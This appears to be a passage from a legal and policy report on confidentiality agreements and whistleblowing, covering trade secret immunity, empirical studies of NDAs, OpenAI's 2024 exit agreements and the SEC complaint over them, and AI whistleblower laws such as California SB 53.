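On the narrow reading, the immunity does not affect the contract claim. It removes liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law", but a promise to keep quiet is enforceable under contract law. Congress could have added "or contract" to that phrase but did not. Nearly every state has adopted some form of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which also treats the two separately. It replaces certain overlapping claims but expressly preserves contractual remedies.

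The broad reading starts from the immunity's purpose. Menell had promised it would assure employees that they "do not violate their NDAs" by consulting a lawyer about a confidential report. Congress then required employers to include notice of the immunity in contracts covering trade secrets "or other confidential information". That notice would mislead employees if the employer could sue over the same disclosure under a different legal claim.

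*FirstEnergy* partly supports both sides. The judge held that the immunity barred Clearsulting from suing for breach of contract to the extent that Pircio's activity was protected. He first relied on the statute's text, which suggests the broad reading, but then restated the point by explaining that Pircio's employment contract had incorporated the immunity. If the contract was the real reason, the ruling would not help someone whose contract never mentioned the immunity.

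The narrow reading fits the words of the statute better, and an employee cannot count on a court to adopt the broader one. Oddly, the narrow reading gives an employee express federal immunity for reporting a company's most valuable technical secret but not for reporting a merely confidential memo, because disclosing the memo was never a trade secret violation. An employee who reports the memo has to rely on a savings clause, a rule such as the SEC's, or the argument that enforcing the confidentiality agreement would violate public policy.

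That last argument can still be made for reports to government. In August 2025 a federal court in Illinois considered a contract claim against Joshua Callington, an auditor who had given confidential documents to *The New York Times*. The judge refused to excuse him but acknowledged that whistleblowers may have some protection when they disclose such information to an appropriate government authority, according to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025).

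A savings clause can also fail to protect an employee who keeps documents. Elizabeth Cooley, the former chief compliance officer of ERMI, a company that leases orthopaedic equipment, sued it under the False Claims Act. ERMI countersued because she had kept confidential documents. The savings clause in her agreement allowed her to provide information to government agencies about conduct that she reasonably believed was illegal. In *United States of America ex rel. et al v. ERMI, LLC* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia let the contract claim continue because it was too early to tell how closely the documents related to her case. He added that the clause covered "providing" information but not "retaining" it, so it would not protect her for any document she had kept and never given to the government.

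## Whether unenforceable clauses still silence employees

The NRC forbids clauses that "discourage" reports, and the SEC acts against restrictive wording without proof that it silenced anyone. Both agencies assume that people may obey a clause that no court would enforce. The ideal test would include such a clause in only some employees' contracts and compare how many in each group reported to a regulator. Nobody appears to have done this for reports to the NRC or the SEC. The available evidence comes from research on leases and noncompete agreements, and on what workers did after their states restricted NDAs.

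### What people believe about clauses they have signed

In *On the Surprising Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, the legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin examined 70 leases from Greater Boston and found that landlords frequently used terms that were legally dubious or clearly invalid in Massachusetts. A survey of 279 tenants suggested that people in a dispute with their landlord are likely to assume that the lease is enforceable as written. *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin 2019) found experimentally that such terms lead tenants to bear costs that the law puts on landlords.

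Noncompetes, which bar employees from joining a competitor after they leave, are closer to NDAs. Some states refuse to enforce them, but employers there use them anyway. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) found that employees hold persistently inaccurate beliefs about whether noncompetes are enforceable. Those who wrongly believe theirs is enforceable probably pass up better jobs because of that belief, and they also think their employer is more likely to sue.

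Prescott and Starr also ran an experiment in which they told employees whether their noncompetes were enforceable. The information changed what employees believed and what they expected to do. But employees apparently still considered even an unenforceable noncompete when deciding whether they would take a new job. They may have feared a lawsuit that they would eventually win, or felt they should keep a promise. The experiment measured what people said they would do, which can differ from what they do when a job offer arrives.

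In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr observed actual behaviour in an experiment with two finance firms that made about 14,000 offers of short-term work to freelance recruiters. They randomly varied whether an offer included a noncompete, how prominent it was and how long it lasted. Removing the noncompete increased movement between the competing firms by 30 to 57 percent. Many workers seemed not to know about the clause until the firm wrote to them after the job ended. This is strong evidence that clauses change behaviour, but it does not isolate clauses that a court would refuse to enforce.

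### What workers said after states narrowed NDAs

Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied three state laws that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. California's took effect in January 2019, New Jersey's in March 2019 and Illinois's in January 2020. New Jersey's law was the narrowest, covering only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. Employers in all three states could still use NDAs to protect trade secrets.

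The main data came from about 3.65 million reviews posted between January 2015 and June 2021 on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers anonymously. Data from 33,000 users of the pay website Payscale showed how common NDAs were in each industry, from 41 percent of workers in construction to 70 percent in professional, scientific and technical services.

The three states also passed other laws against harassment at about the same time, so a simple comparison with other states could not have separated the laws' effects. Sockin and colleagues instead compared, within each state, industries with many NDAs to industries with few, before and after the change. They then subtracted the same difference for states that had not changed their laws.

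In an industry where 60 percent of workers had NDAs, about the average, ratings fell by 0.16 stars on a five-star scale, or nearly 5 percent. Workers wrote roughly 8 percent more about the drawbacks of their jobs but no more about the advantages. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22 percent, though this is only about four more reviews per thousand. People who left poor reviews also became 23 percent less likely to hide their job titles, which suggests they were less afraid.

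The final version of the research appeared in 2026 with similar figures. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), ratings fell mainly at companies that already had low ones. This would be expected if NDAs had been hiding real problems. The press also received more information. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that companies in states with new NDA laws attracted more news coverage than other companies, and that the articles became more negative.

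These results show that NDAs suppress speech, but they do not directly test the assumption behind the NRC's and SEC's rules that even unenforceable clauses silence employees. Before the laws changed, an employer might have won a lawsuit over a public review or a leak to a newspaper, so workers who kept quiet may have judged their legal risk correctly.

### Reports to regulators

Complaints to federal agencies are a better test because courts already protected many of them, including charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). If the new state laws led more people to file charges, clauses that could not legally prevent those charges had probably been deterring people from filing.

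Sockin and colleagues found that sexual harassment charges filed with the EEOC rose by 26 percent after the three states narrowed NDAs. The increase was 33 percent for men and 16 percent for women, though the increase for women was not statistically significant. The EEOC's data did not identify industries, so this comparison could not separate the effect of the NDA laws from that of other harassment laws the states had passed.

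The researchers also counted inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, that followed complaints. These rose by an estimated 43 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect. The Covid-19 pandemic also began soon after the laws took effect and gave workers new hazards to complain about. Sockin and colleagues reasonably called their evidence on agencies "suggestive".

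*Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, comes closest to testing how NDAs affect safety reports. It compared facilities in states that restricted NDAs with facilities elsewhere and found that OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers increased significantly in the states with restrictions. The increase was larger in industries that used NDAs heavily. Injuries then fell at the inspected facilities but rose at the same companies' facilities in states that had not changed their laws.

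That last finding complicates the results of deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*. They studied 13 states that restricted NDAs between 2018 and 2020 and compared each company's locations there with its locations in other states. Injuries fell by about 6 percent where the law had changed, relative to the other locations. If injuries were rising at the other locations because of the same laws, the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Hours worked also fell by about 4 percent, which would reduce injuries even if the work was no safer. Ljungqvist (2026), in *Discussion of "Non-Disclosure Agreements and the Market for Talent"*, praised the design but raised the issues of spillovers between locations and other policies that came with the NDA laws.

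No study appears to have compared reports to the SEC before and after it acted against a company's agreements. The SEC brought 11 cases over attempts to impede whistleblowers in fiscal year 2024, its highest annual number, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. Researchers could learn a lot by comparing tips about those companies with tips about similar ones, but outsiders would struggle to do this because the SEC protects whistleblowers' identities and does not publicly link its awards to particular cases.

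Publicity might increase reports even if contracts don't change. deHaan and colleagues cite research in which regulators' press releases led to significantly more whistleblower tips at similar facilities. Sockin and colleagues found that news coverage of NDAs accounted for roughly a fifth of the fall in ratings. If employees reported more after an SEC case, it would therefore be hard to tell whether they did so because their agreements had changed or because they had read about the fine.

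### How far this applies to safety reports

A clause could have a weaker or stronger effect on an AI researcher or a reactor engineer than on a Boston tenant. Highly paid employees can more easily afford a lawyer who will tell them that a clause is unenforceable, but they may also have much more to lose if the company disagrees, especially when their wealth is in its shares.

The comparison with noncompetes has a similar problem. A former employer will usually find out that someone has joined a competitor but may never learn who sent a confidential report to a regulator, which should make people less afraid of breaking an NDA. On the other hand, a better job can be worth the risk of breaking a noncompete, whereas someone who reports a danger may gain nothing personally, so even a small fear of being sued could keep them quiet.

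Workers may post employer reviews instead of reporting to regulators, and the reviews are a poor substitute. Koenraadt, Raghunandan and Ruchti (2025), as described by deHaan and colleagues, found that Glassdoor reviews about workplace safety reduced the number of OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers. The employers did not become safer after the reviews. A law that makes people more willing to criticise their employer in public therefore does not necessarily give regulators more information.

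The OSHA research is more relevant, but workplace hazards are often easy to describe without revealing anything secret. A worker can report a missing guard on a machine without sending any documents. Someone who reports that an AI model can help with a cyberattack may have to describe unpublished tests, which the company has a plausible reason to keep confidential. The state laws also left trade secret protection in place, so they offer little evidence about people who believe the information is a legitimate secret. Such people are probably more worried about their NDAs than a factory worker would be, though nobody seems to have measured this.

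### Why some people speak and others do not

Many people report despite their agreements. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees were among the main groups who exposed them. Access to information and the prospect of money both made people significantly more likely to come forward. Some people break NDAs by speaking publicly, where the law protects them less. *I work with people considering breaking their NDA to tell a story* (Steinhorn, 2024) describes five years of advising them.

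These examples show that NDAs do not silence everyone. They cannot show how many people stayed silent, because tip counts and research on reported frauds both leave out cases that nobody reported.

An employee's silence also does not always keep a problem from the regulator, because a colleague may have reported it. When the NRC finally questioned Macktal, its staff already knew about everything he raised. In other cases, the company may have fixed the problem after an internal complaint. But internal channels help only if employees use them, and specialists told GAO that employees hold back when a channel lacks independence or confidentiality.

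Fear of losing their jobs may silence employees more than any contract does. GAO interviewed six organisations that assist whistleblowers or advise employers, and most of their specialists said that retaliation, or the fear of it, discourages reports. One specialist thought the greater fear was blacklisting, which can keep a person from working anywhere in their field. Staff at Google DeepMind have complained of intimidation, which rewriting an NDA would not stop.

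This objection also applies to the research on state laws. California, New Jersey and Illinois protected workers against retaliation at the same time as they narrowed NDAs, so people may have spoken more freely only because they felt safer in their jobs. Two results count against that explanation. The effect on ratings was stronger in industries with more NDAs, although the protection against retaliation did not depend on having one. The effect was also similar for current and former employees, and a company cannot fire someone who has already left. Former employees may still worry about references, but the contract is probably a larger part of the threat to them.

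Most of the specialists GAO interviewed said that overly restrictive or unclear NDAs can deter reports if they do not specify which channels remain open. They explained that employees may not realise a court would refuse to enforce a broad clause. This evidence is expert opinion rather than measurement, and people who advise whistleblowers mostly meet employees who are at least considering a report.

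In 1989, Billie Garde warned that employers would settle less readily if they could not buy silence. Research on other settlements offers some reassurance. Stanford's Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) studied California's STAND Act, which restricts secrecy in settlements over sexual assault and harassment, and found that the dramatic harms critics had predicted did not happen. In Gough's *Breaking The Silence*, an interview study of New Jersey's law, a defence lawyer said the ban had "virtually no effect" on reaching settlements. Harassment settlements may differ from settlements over nuclear or AI safety, where the company may care more about what the regulator learns.

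### Savings clauses in long agreements

No study appears to have compared employee reports before and after an employer added a savings clause. Research on noncompetes suggests that such a clause would help some employees but leave others afraid. A savings clause states that a restriction does not bind employees in certain circumstances. Prescott and Starr gave participants in their experiment similar information directly, and the restriction still influenced some decisions. An exemption on the twelfth page of an employment agreement will probably help less than telling people directly, because many will never read it.

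The restriction also has less effect when people overlook it, as the recruiters in the field experiment showed, but only until the company reminds them of it. Companies often do so when someone leaves, in a letter about continuing duties of confidentiality. If the letter repeats the restriction but not the exemption, a former employee may remember only the restriction when they are most likely to make a report.

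Vague exemptions also help only readers who already know what the law permits, and the research on leases and noncompetes suggests that many do not. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned about agreements that forbid sharing information "to the extent permitted by law". According to Compliance Week, the bureau accepted that this wording technically permits whistleblowing but said that it still has a chilling effect. Fisher Phillips' *OSHA Makes It Harder to Settle Whistleblower Claims* explains that OSHA has objected to settlements with broad secrecy clauses that apply "except as provided by law".

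The American Accounting Association's *Emphasizing protections against retaliation inhibits whistleblowing, new research suggests* describes research in which stressing protections against retaliation made people less willing to report. A long list of punishments that the employer promises not to impose may remind employees of what could happen to them. A savings clause would probably work better if it simply listed the agencies and what employees may tell them.

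The exemption should be in the same paragraph as the restriction, and in every exit letter or reminder that repeats the restriction. Better still, the employer can define confidential information so that the duty of secrecy never applies to reports to government. Employees would then not have to find an exception on a later page and decide whether to trust it.

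## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 complaint to the SEC

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and warned them that they could lose their equity if they refused. Most of what the public knows about these agreements comes from Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who obtained hundreds of pages of company documents and published some of them.

### What departing employees had to sign

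OpenAI's employees often get most of their expected pay as equity, which vests on a schedule. Under the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles the equity, a former employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose even vested equity, which employees tend to regard as already theirs.

A general release is normally a promise to drop any legal claims against the employer. The one OpenAI sent to departing employees also forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, Piper wrote in her first article, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. Acknowledging that the agreement existed would also break it. Anyone who signed and later broke the promise could lose their vested equity.

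The ban on mentioning the agreement helped to hide its other terms. Former employees could not warn current ones, and a regulator had no reason to ask for a document it did not know existed.

OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the holding company's documents allowed 60. A company representative refused one employee's request for another week to study them, and another representative warned a second employee that not signing "could impact your equity". In return for a signature, OpenAI offered only equity that the employee had already earned, whereas Joseph Macktal, the electrician at Comanche Peak, had received $15,000 in his settlement.

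When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he would be shut out of future tender offers, in which a private company lets people sell their shares. Someone who can never take part in one may own equity worth millions on paper without being able to turn any of it into cash. The holding company's documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could sell, so it could make a critic's equity almost useless and still truthfully claim that it had never taken any away.

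### Kokotajlo refuses to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, focusing on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced his resignation on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In a comment on 11 May, he added that he had refused to sign the nondisparagement agreement. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

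His reason, quoted in AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, was that he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would say. (AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports AI employees who raise concerns.) He also said he was not completely free to speak, because he was still bound by the promise of confidentiality he had made to OpenAI when he joined.

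Kokotajlo therefore gained less by refusing to sign than the publicity suggested. He could publicly call OpenAI reckless, but OpenAI could still sue him under the older agreement if he revealed an unpublished test result to support the charge. Refusing also made little difference to his right to report to the SEC. As the SEC reads its rule, colleagues who had signed everything had the same right, though they might not have known it.

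### The apology and the release

Vox published Piper's first article on 17 May. OpenAI initially responded, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on X. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

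On 22 May Piper reported that Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents in April 2023. Kwon had signed a separation letter under which a departing employee had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. The signatures do not prove that either executive read every clause, but OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether the documents contradicted Altman's statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) noted in *OpenAI Fallout* that exit documents dated as late as 29 April 2024 still contained the terms.

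OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the nondisparagement terms. It also removed those terms from its standard exit documents. In a public statement, it made an exception for agreements with a mutual nondisparagement promise.

Mowshowitz doubted that the release was legally binding, because OpenAI had received nothing in return for it and had written only that it did not "intend" to enforce the terms. But if California law governs the agreements, a written release is valid even if the company received nothing in return (section 1541 of the state's Civil Code). Elsewhere, a former employee who spoke out in reliance on OpenAI's promise would have a good argument that the company could not go back on it. The word "intend" is a better reason for caution, because a company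 that says it does not intend to enforce a right has not clearly given it up.

The exception for mutual agreements probably matters most for senior people, who have the bargaining power to make a company promise silence in return and may also know the most about its decisions. AIWI reports that five people have disclosed that OpenAI released them, while an estimate posted on LessWrong put the number who may have signed at more than 500.

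### The letter of 1 July 2024

In June 2024 one or more current or former OpenAI employees filed a complaint with the SEC through the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. On 1 July the firm sent a seven-page follow-up letter to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler. A copy of the letter went to Congress, and the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, gave it to The Washington Post, which published *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

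The complaint and the agreements attached to it remain confidential. The letter refers to OpenAI's "prior NDAs", and Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* noted that it was unclear whether those NDAs were still in effect. The attached agreements may also differ from the exit documents that Vox published. Outsiders can compare the whistleblowers' description of the clauses with the SEC's earlier cases but cannot check all the wording. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations.

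The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations. Telling the SEC that a company misled its investors disparages the company, so a lifelong ban with no exception covers such a report. The letter relied on a 2022 case against Brink's, the security company, whose employees faced a $75,000 penalty if they disclosed confidential information without permission. That case was about confidentiality rather than criticism, but the missing exemption and the fixed financial threat are similar. OpenAI could reply, as WilmerHale did for KBR, that nobody would read such a clause as covering the government, but this is less convincing when a wrong guess could cost an employee most of their savings.

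According to the letter, employees needed OpenAI's permission to disclose confidential information to federal authorities. If the agreements did require this, it is the strongest of the four allegations, because the SEC punished KBR for a consent requirement that did not mention the government. OpenAI's best defence would be that the requirement was general and that its policies separately allowed reports to agencies, but D. E. Shaw had similar policies and was still penalised.

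The letter objected to OpenAI's ban on disclosing the agreements themselves. An employee who wants to report an unlawful gag clause has to show somebody the clause. The letter cited the SEC's case against J.P. Morgan, whose clients had to keep the existence and terms of their releases confidential. But those clients also had to keep quiet about the underlying dispute, and the SEC did not hold that secrecy about an agreement's terms is always unlawful. Many ordinary settlements require it. The allegation is therefore sound if OpenAI's ban kept people from showing the agreement to the SEC, but much weaker as an objection to keeping the terms from journalists.

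**Waiver of awards.** The whistleblowers alleged that employees had to give up any payment the government might owe them for reporting. The SEC had already punished Monolith for this requirement, and it has since acted against eight more companies, including Foot Locker in 2026. The allegation therefore has stronger precedents now than when the whistleblowers made it.

Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, also alleged to The Washington Post that the agreements threatened employees with prosecution under trade secret law and did not acknowledge their right to report to the government. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists the Defend Trade Secrets Act among the laws that the firm thought OpenAI might have broken. That act would do little here because its penalty for omitting the notice of immunity is weak. Rule 21F-17 is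 more useful, because a warning that disclosure is a crime, with no mention that reports to officials are immune, could impede a report at least as much as KBR's warning about dismissal.

The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell past and present employees about their rights. The last request was conventional, since KBR had agreed to contact employees in the same way. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) adds that the complaint also made a more ambitious request, for an investigation of any misconduct that the agreements might have deterred employees from disclosing.

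### Reports to regulators and public criticism

All four allegations in the letter depend on what employees could tell the government or earn by telling it. The scandal in May was instead about Kokotajlo's wish to criticise OpenAI in public, which Rule 21F-17 does not protect. OpenAI could have kept its lifelong ban on public criticism without breaking that rule if it had exempted reports to the SEC and let whistleblowers keep their awards.

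OpenAI's remedy in May did not fully answer the July letter. OpenAI stopped enforcing the nondisparagement terms, which dealt with the first allegation for everyone whose agreement was not mutual, but this did not remove a consent requirement from an employment contract or restore a right to awards. Whether an agreement was mutual is also irrelevant under the SEC's rule, because a company's promise not to criticise an employee does not make it acceptable to stop that employee from reporting to the SEC.

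### OpenAI's answers to Congress

In a letter dated 22 July, five senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements (Senator Brian Schatz's office, 2024). They also asked it to remove any other provision that could penalise employees for raising concerns publicly, such as the power to block share sales in tender offers.

Kwon replied on 31 July. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), the company pledged not to enforce the nondisparagement agreements but kept the exception for mutual ones. Kwon did not answer the question about tender offers, but repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so. A spokesperson had earlier told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that OpenAI did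 not expect this to change. The spokesperson's statement offered some reassurance to people who join a competitor, but did not mention people who criticise the company.

The next day Grassley sent Altman three questions, with a deadline of 15 August. Grassley (2024) asked:

- whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, with copies of the new versions;
- how many requests it had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed each disclosure;
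- how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and on what basis and with what outcome.

The second question was a clever test of the consent requirement, although even a truthful answer could have been hard to interpret. If OpenAI had received no requests for consent, perhaps nobody had anything to report, or perhaps the requirement had deterred people from reporting, since someone who wants to report an employer confidentially is unlikely to ask that employer for permission.

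OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local agency. She added that OpenAI had voided the nondisparagement provisions in May and updated its documents. Senator Chuck Grassley's staff had asked for the agreements twice in July but had still not received them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). No formal reply to the three questions has become public. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a later press release from Grassley's office about his federal bill, mentions the letter but no answer.

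On 8 August two Democrats in Congress asked which document governs if the employee handbook permits reports to government but an employment or severance agreement restricts them (Warren and Trahan, 2024). The question is central to OpenAI's defence. A lawyer might answer that the signed contract governs, or that a court would read the two together. An employee should not need a lawyer to find out, and the D. E. Shaw case suggests that the SEC would fault the contract either way.

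### The policy on raising concerns

In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which said the company did not prohibit anyone from reporting to the SEC or any other agency that enforces laws, or from giving such agencies documents (OpenAI, 2024). This was better than J.P. Morgan's exception because it let staff make the first contact. But the policy did not mention awards or whether employees had to tell the company about a report. It also left out Congress, which does not enforce laws.

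In January 2026, OpenAI replaced the policy with a much longer version that fills some of these gaps (OpenAI 2026). Under the new version, employees are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and do not have to notify OpenAI first. The authorities now include Congress, and the policy directs employees to the California Attorney General's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. It also treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, so an employee can report a danger internally without alleging that anyone broke a rule.

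The new wording is less helpful about documents. The section on outside reporting no longer mentions them, while the list of misconduct includes taking OpenAI's documents outside its computer systems "unless protected by law". An employee who wants to send the SEC a test report would have to know what the law protects, and even judges have disagreed about that in cases on trade secret immunity. The policy still does not mention awards.

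When it announced the revision, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It wrote that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to the right to make protected disclosures. This summarizes the law fairly for readers who already know what a protected disclosure is, but others may remember only the prohibition.

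AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive among leading AI companies, but doubted that employees could enforce its promises in court. American employers often reserve the right to dismiss staff at will, and an internal policy does not usually override that right. The doubt matters more for a promise not to retaliate than for permission to report, because if OpenAI sued someone for a report that its published policy allowed, the policy would be strong evidence for the defence.

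### What other developers changed

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, had used nondisparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. After LessWrong users discussed these terms in July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the site that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed such an agreement could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. Public reporting does not suggest that Anthropic had threatened vested equity as OpenAI had.

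The other large developers disclosed much less. AIWI cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, which scored companies out of ten on whether their secrecy and nondisparagement agreements allow safety reports. Anthropic received ten, and OpenAI and Google each received seven. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received zero because they had published nothing on the subject, so their contracts could be better or worse than OpenAI's were. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, answered AIWI's request to publish its whistleblowing policy with a cease-and-desist letter.

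In December 2023, Google employees won a $27 million settlement over claims that the company's confidentiality rules blocked whistleblowing and other protected activity, their lawyer told The Washington Post. They did not need the SEC to act, because California law lets workers sue for breaches of the state's labour code and keep part of the penalties.

### No public outcome

As of December 2026, no outcome of the complaint against OpenAI is public. Kohn said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to it, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. AIWI's account of the case, updated in 2026, records no known action. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential and often closes them without an announcement, so it may have closed an investigation, may still be conducting one, or may never have opened one.

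Federal law generally gives the SEC five years to seek a civil penalty, so it still has until April 2029 to act on agreements signed in April 2024. OpenAI's changes since then would not prevent a case, as Foot Locker's penalty shows.

The likely size of a penalty is very uncertain. If 500 people signed, the penalty would be about $500,000 at Foot Locker's rate of about $1,000 per agreement, and $12.5 million at D. E. Shaw's rate of $25,000. The SEC pays whistleblower awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so the whistleblowers would get nothing at Foot Locker's rate.

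The letter also argued that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI obliged agencies such as the SEC to act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That removes an argument for urgency, but Rule 21F-17 never depended on the order.

### What no court decided

OpenAI backed down before anyone sued, so no judge considered whether it could have taken the equity. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", though that does not necessarily mean it was unlawful. Kokotajlo could have argued that he had agreed to sign a general release, and that a general release does not include a lifelong ban on criticism. He could also have argued that OpenAI gave him nothing in return for promising not to criticize it, since he had already earned the equity. OpenAI would have answered that the equity was always conditional on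 signing, so letting him keep it was a real benefit. His first argument seems stronger, because otherwise the term "general release" would have allowed OpenAI to demand almost anything from departing employees.

No one tested OpenAI's power to exclude people from tender offers. That power would be harder to challenge than a written clause, because a company with absolute discretion need not give a reason. If OpenAI had threatened to exclude someone to stop them from contacting the SEC, the threat would have broken Rule 21F-17, but quietly leaving a public critic off the list of sellers would not break the rule.

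Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, concluded that OpenAI had retreated because of media coverage and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection. Their conclusion about the law is right for public criticism, which was what he wanted to protect. It is less true of reports to the SEC, where the law already favoured employees but the agreements gave them little reason to think so. Rule 21F-17 would not stop another AI company from asking departing staff for a lifelong promise not to criticise it in public, provided that the agreement clearly exempts reports to the SEC and preserves their right to whistleblower awards.

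## AI statutes and the reports they protect

In 2024, OpenAI's whistleblowers had to rely on a rule written for securities fraud, because no American law dealt specifically with reports by AI employees. California passed such a law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws for AI developers that take effect a year after California's, and Congress is considering a federal bill. Older laws that don't mention AI often protect people whom the new ones leave out.

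| Law | Who can report | About what | To whom | Effect on contracts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53's developer rules | State Attorney General, federal authorities, some managers and colleagues | Bans rules and contracts that prevent a report | Lawsuit, injunction, attorney's fees |
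| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of any law | Any government agency, managers | Bans rules and policies that prevent a report, except for trade secrets | Lawsuit, damages, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, many contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Any public body, supervisors | None | Lawsuit, reinstatement, back pay |
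| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Government bodies, supervisors | Bans rules and policies that prevent reports of violations | Lawsuit, damages |
| S. 1792 (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law; mishandled dangers; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Voids waivers of rights | Labor Department complaint, then lawsuit; double back pay |
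| FAR 52.203-19 | Federal contractors' employees and subcontractors | Waste, fraud or abuse on a government contract | Designated federal investigators | Bans restrictive confidentiality agreements | Loss of federal money |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone with information from work | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Authorities, employers, sometimes the public | Voids waivers; penalises hindering a report | Immunity from liability; national courts |

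### California's rule for safety staff

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its anti-gag rule bars them from adopting or enforcing a policy, or entering into a contract, that prevents a "covered employee" from making certain reports, so signing such a contract is itself a breach.

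The word "prevents" in SB 53 is narrower than the NRC's "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage". A lifelong promise not to criticise the company, with no exception for statements to government, would prevent anyone who obeyed it from reporting. A duty to warn the company first is harder to classify, because the employee can still report. The developer could argue that such a clause only makes reporting uncomfortable. An employee could answer that SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally, but the legislature could have written "discourage" if it had wanted to ban discouragement.

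SB 53 is more lenient toward old contracts than new ones. A developer may not enforce a forbidden clause that an employee signed in 2023, but SB 53 does not expressly require the developer to withdraw it. The developer must still tell covered employees about their rights, through either workplace notices or an annual written notice that each of them acknowledges.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries from losing control of a model, and harmful thefts of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A researcher who tests whether a model can help build a weapon clearly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the training computers and notices that someone has altered the test results probably does not.

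The definition also leaves out contractors. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. SB 53 also does not mention former employees, even though the OpenAI dispute involved them. An exit agreement signed on someone's last day is a contract with an employee, so the ban should cover it. But a person who reports a year later may no longer be a covered employee, and the company could argue that SB 53 does not protect the report.

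### What a Californian safety researcher can report

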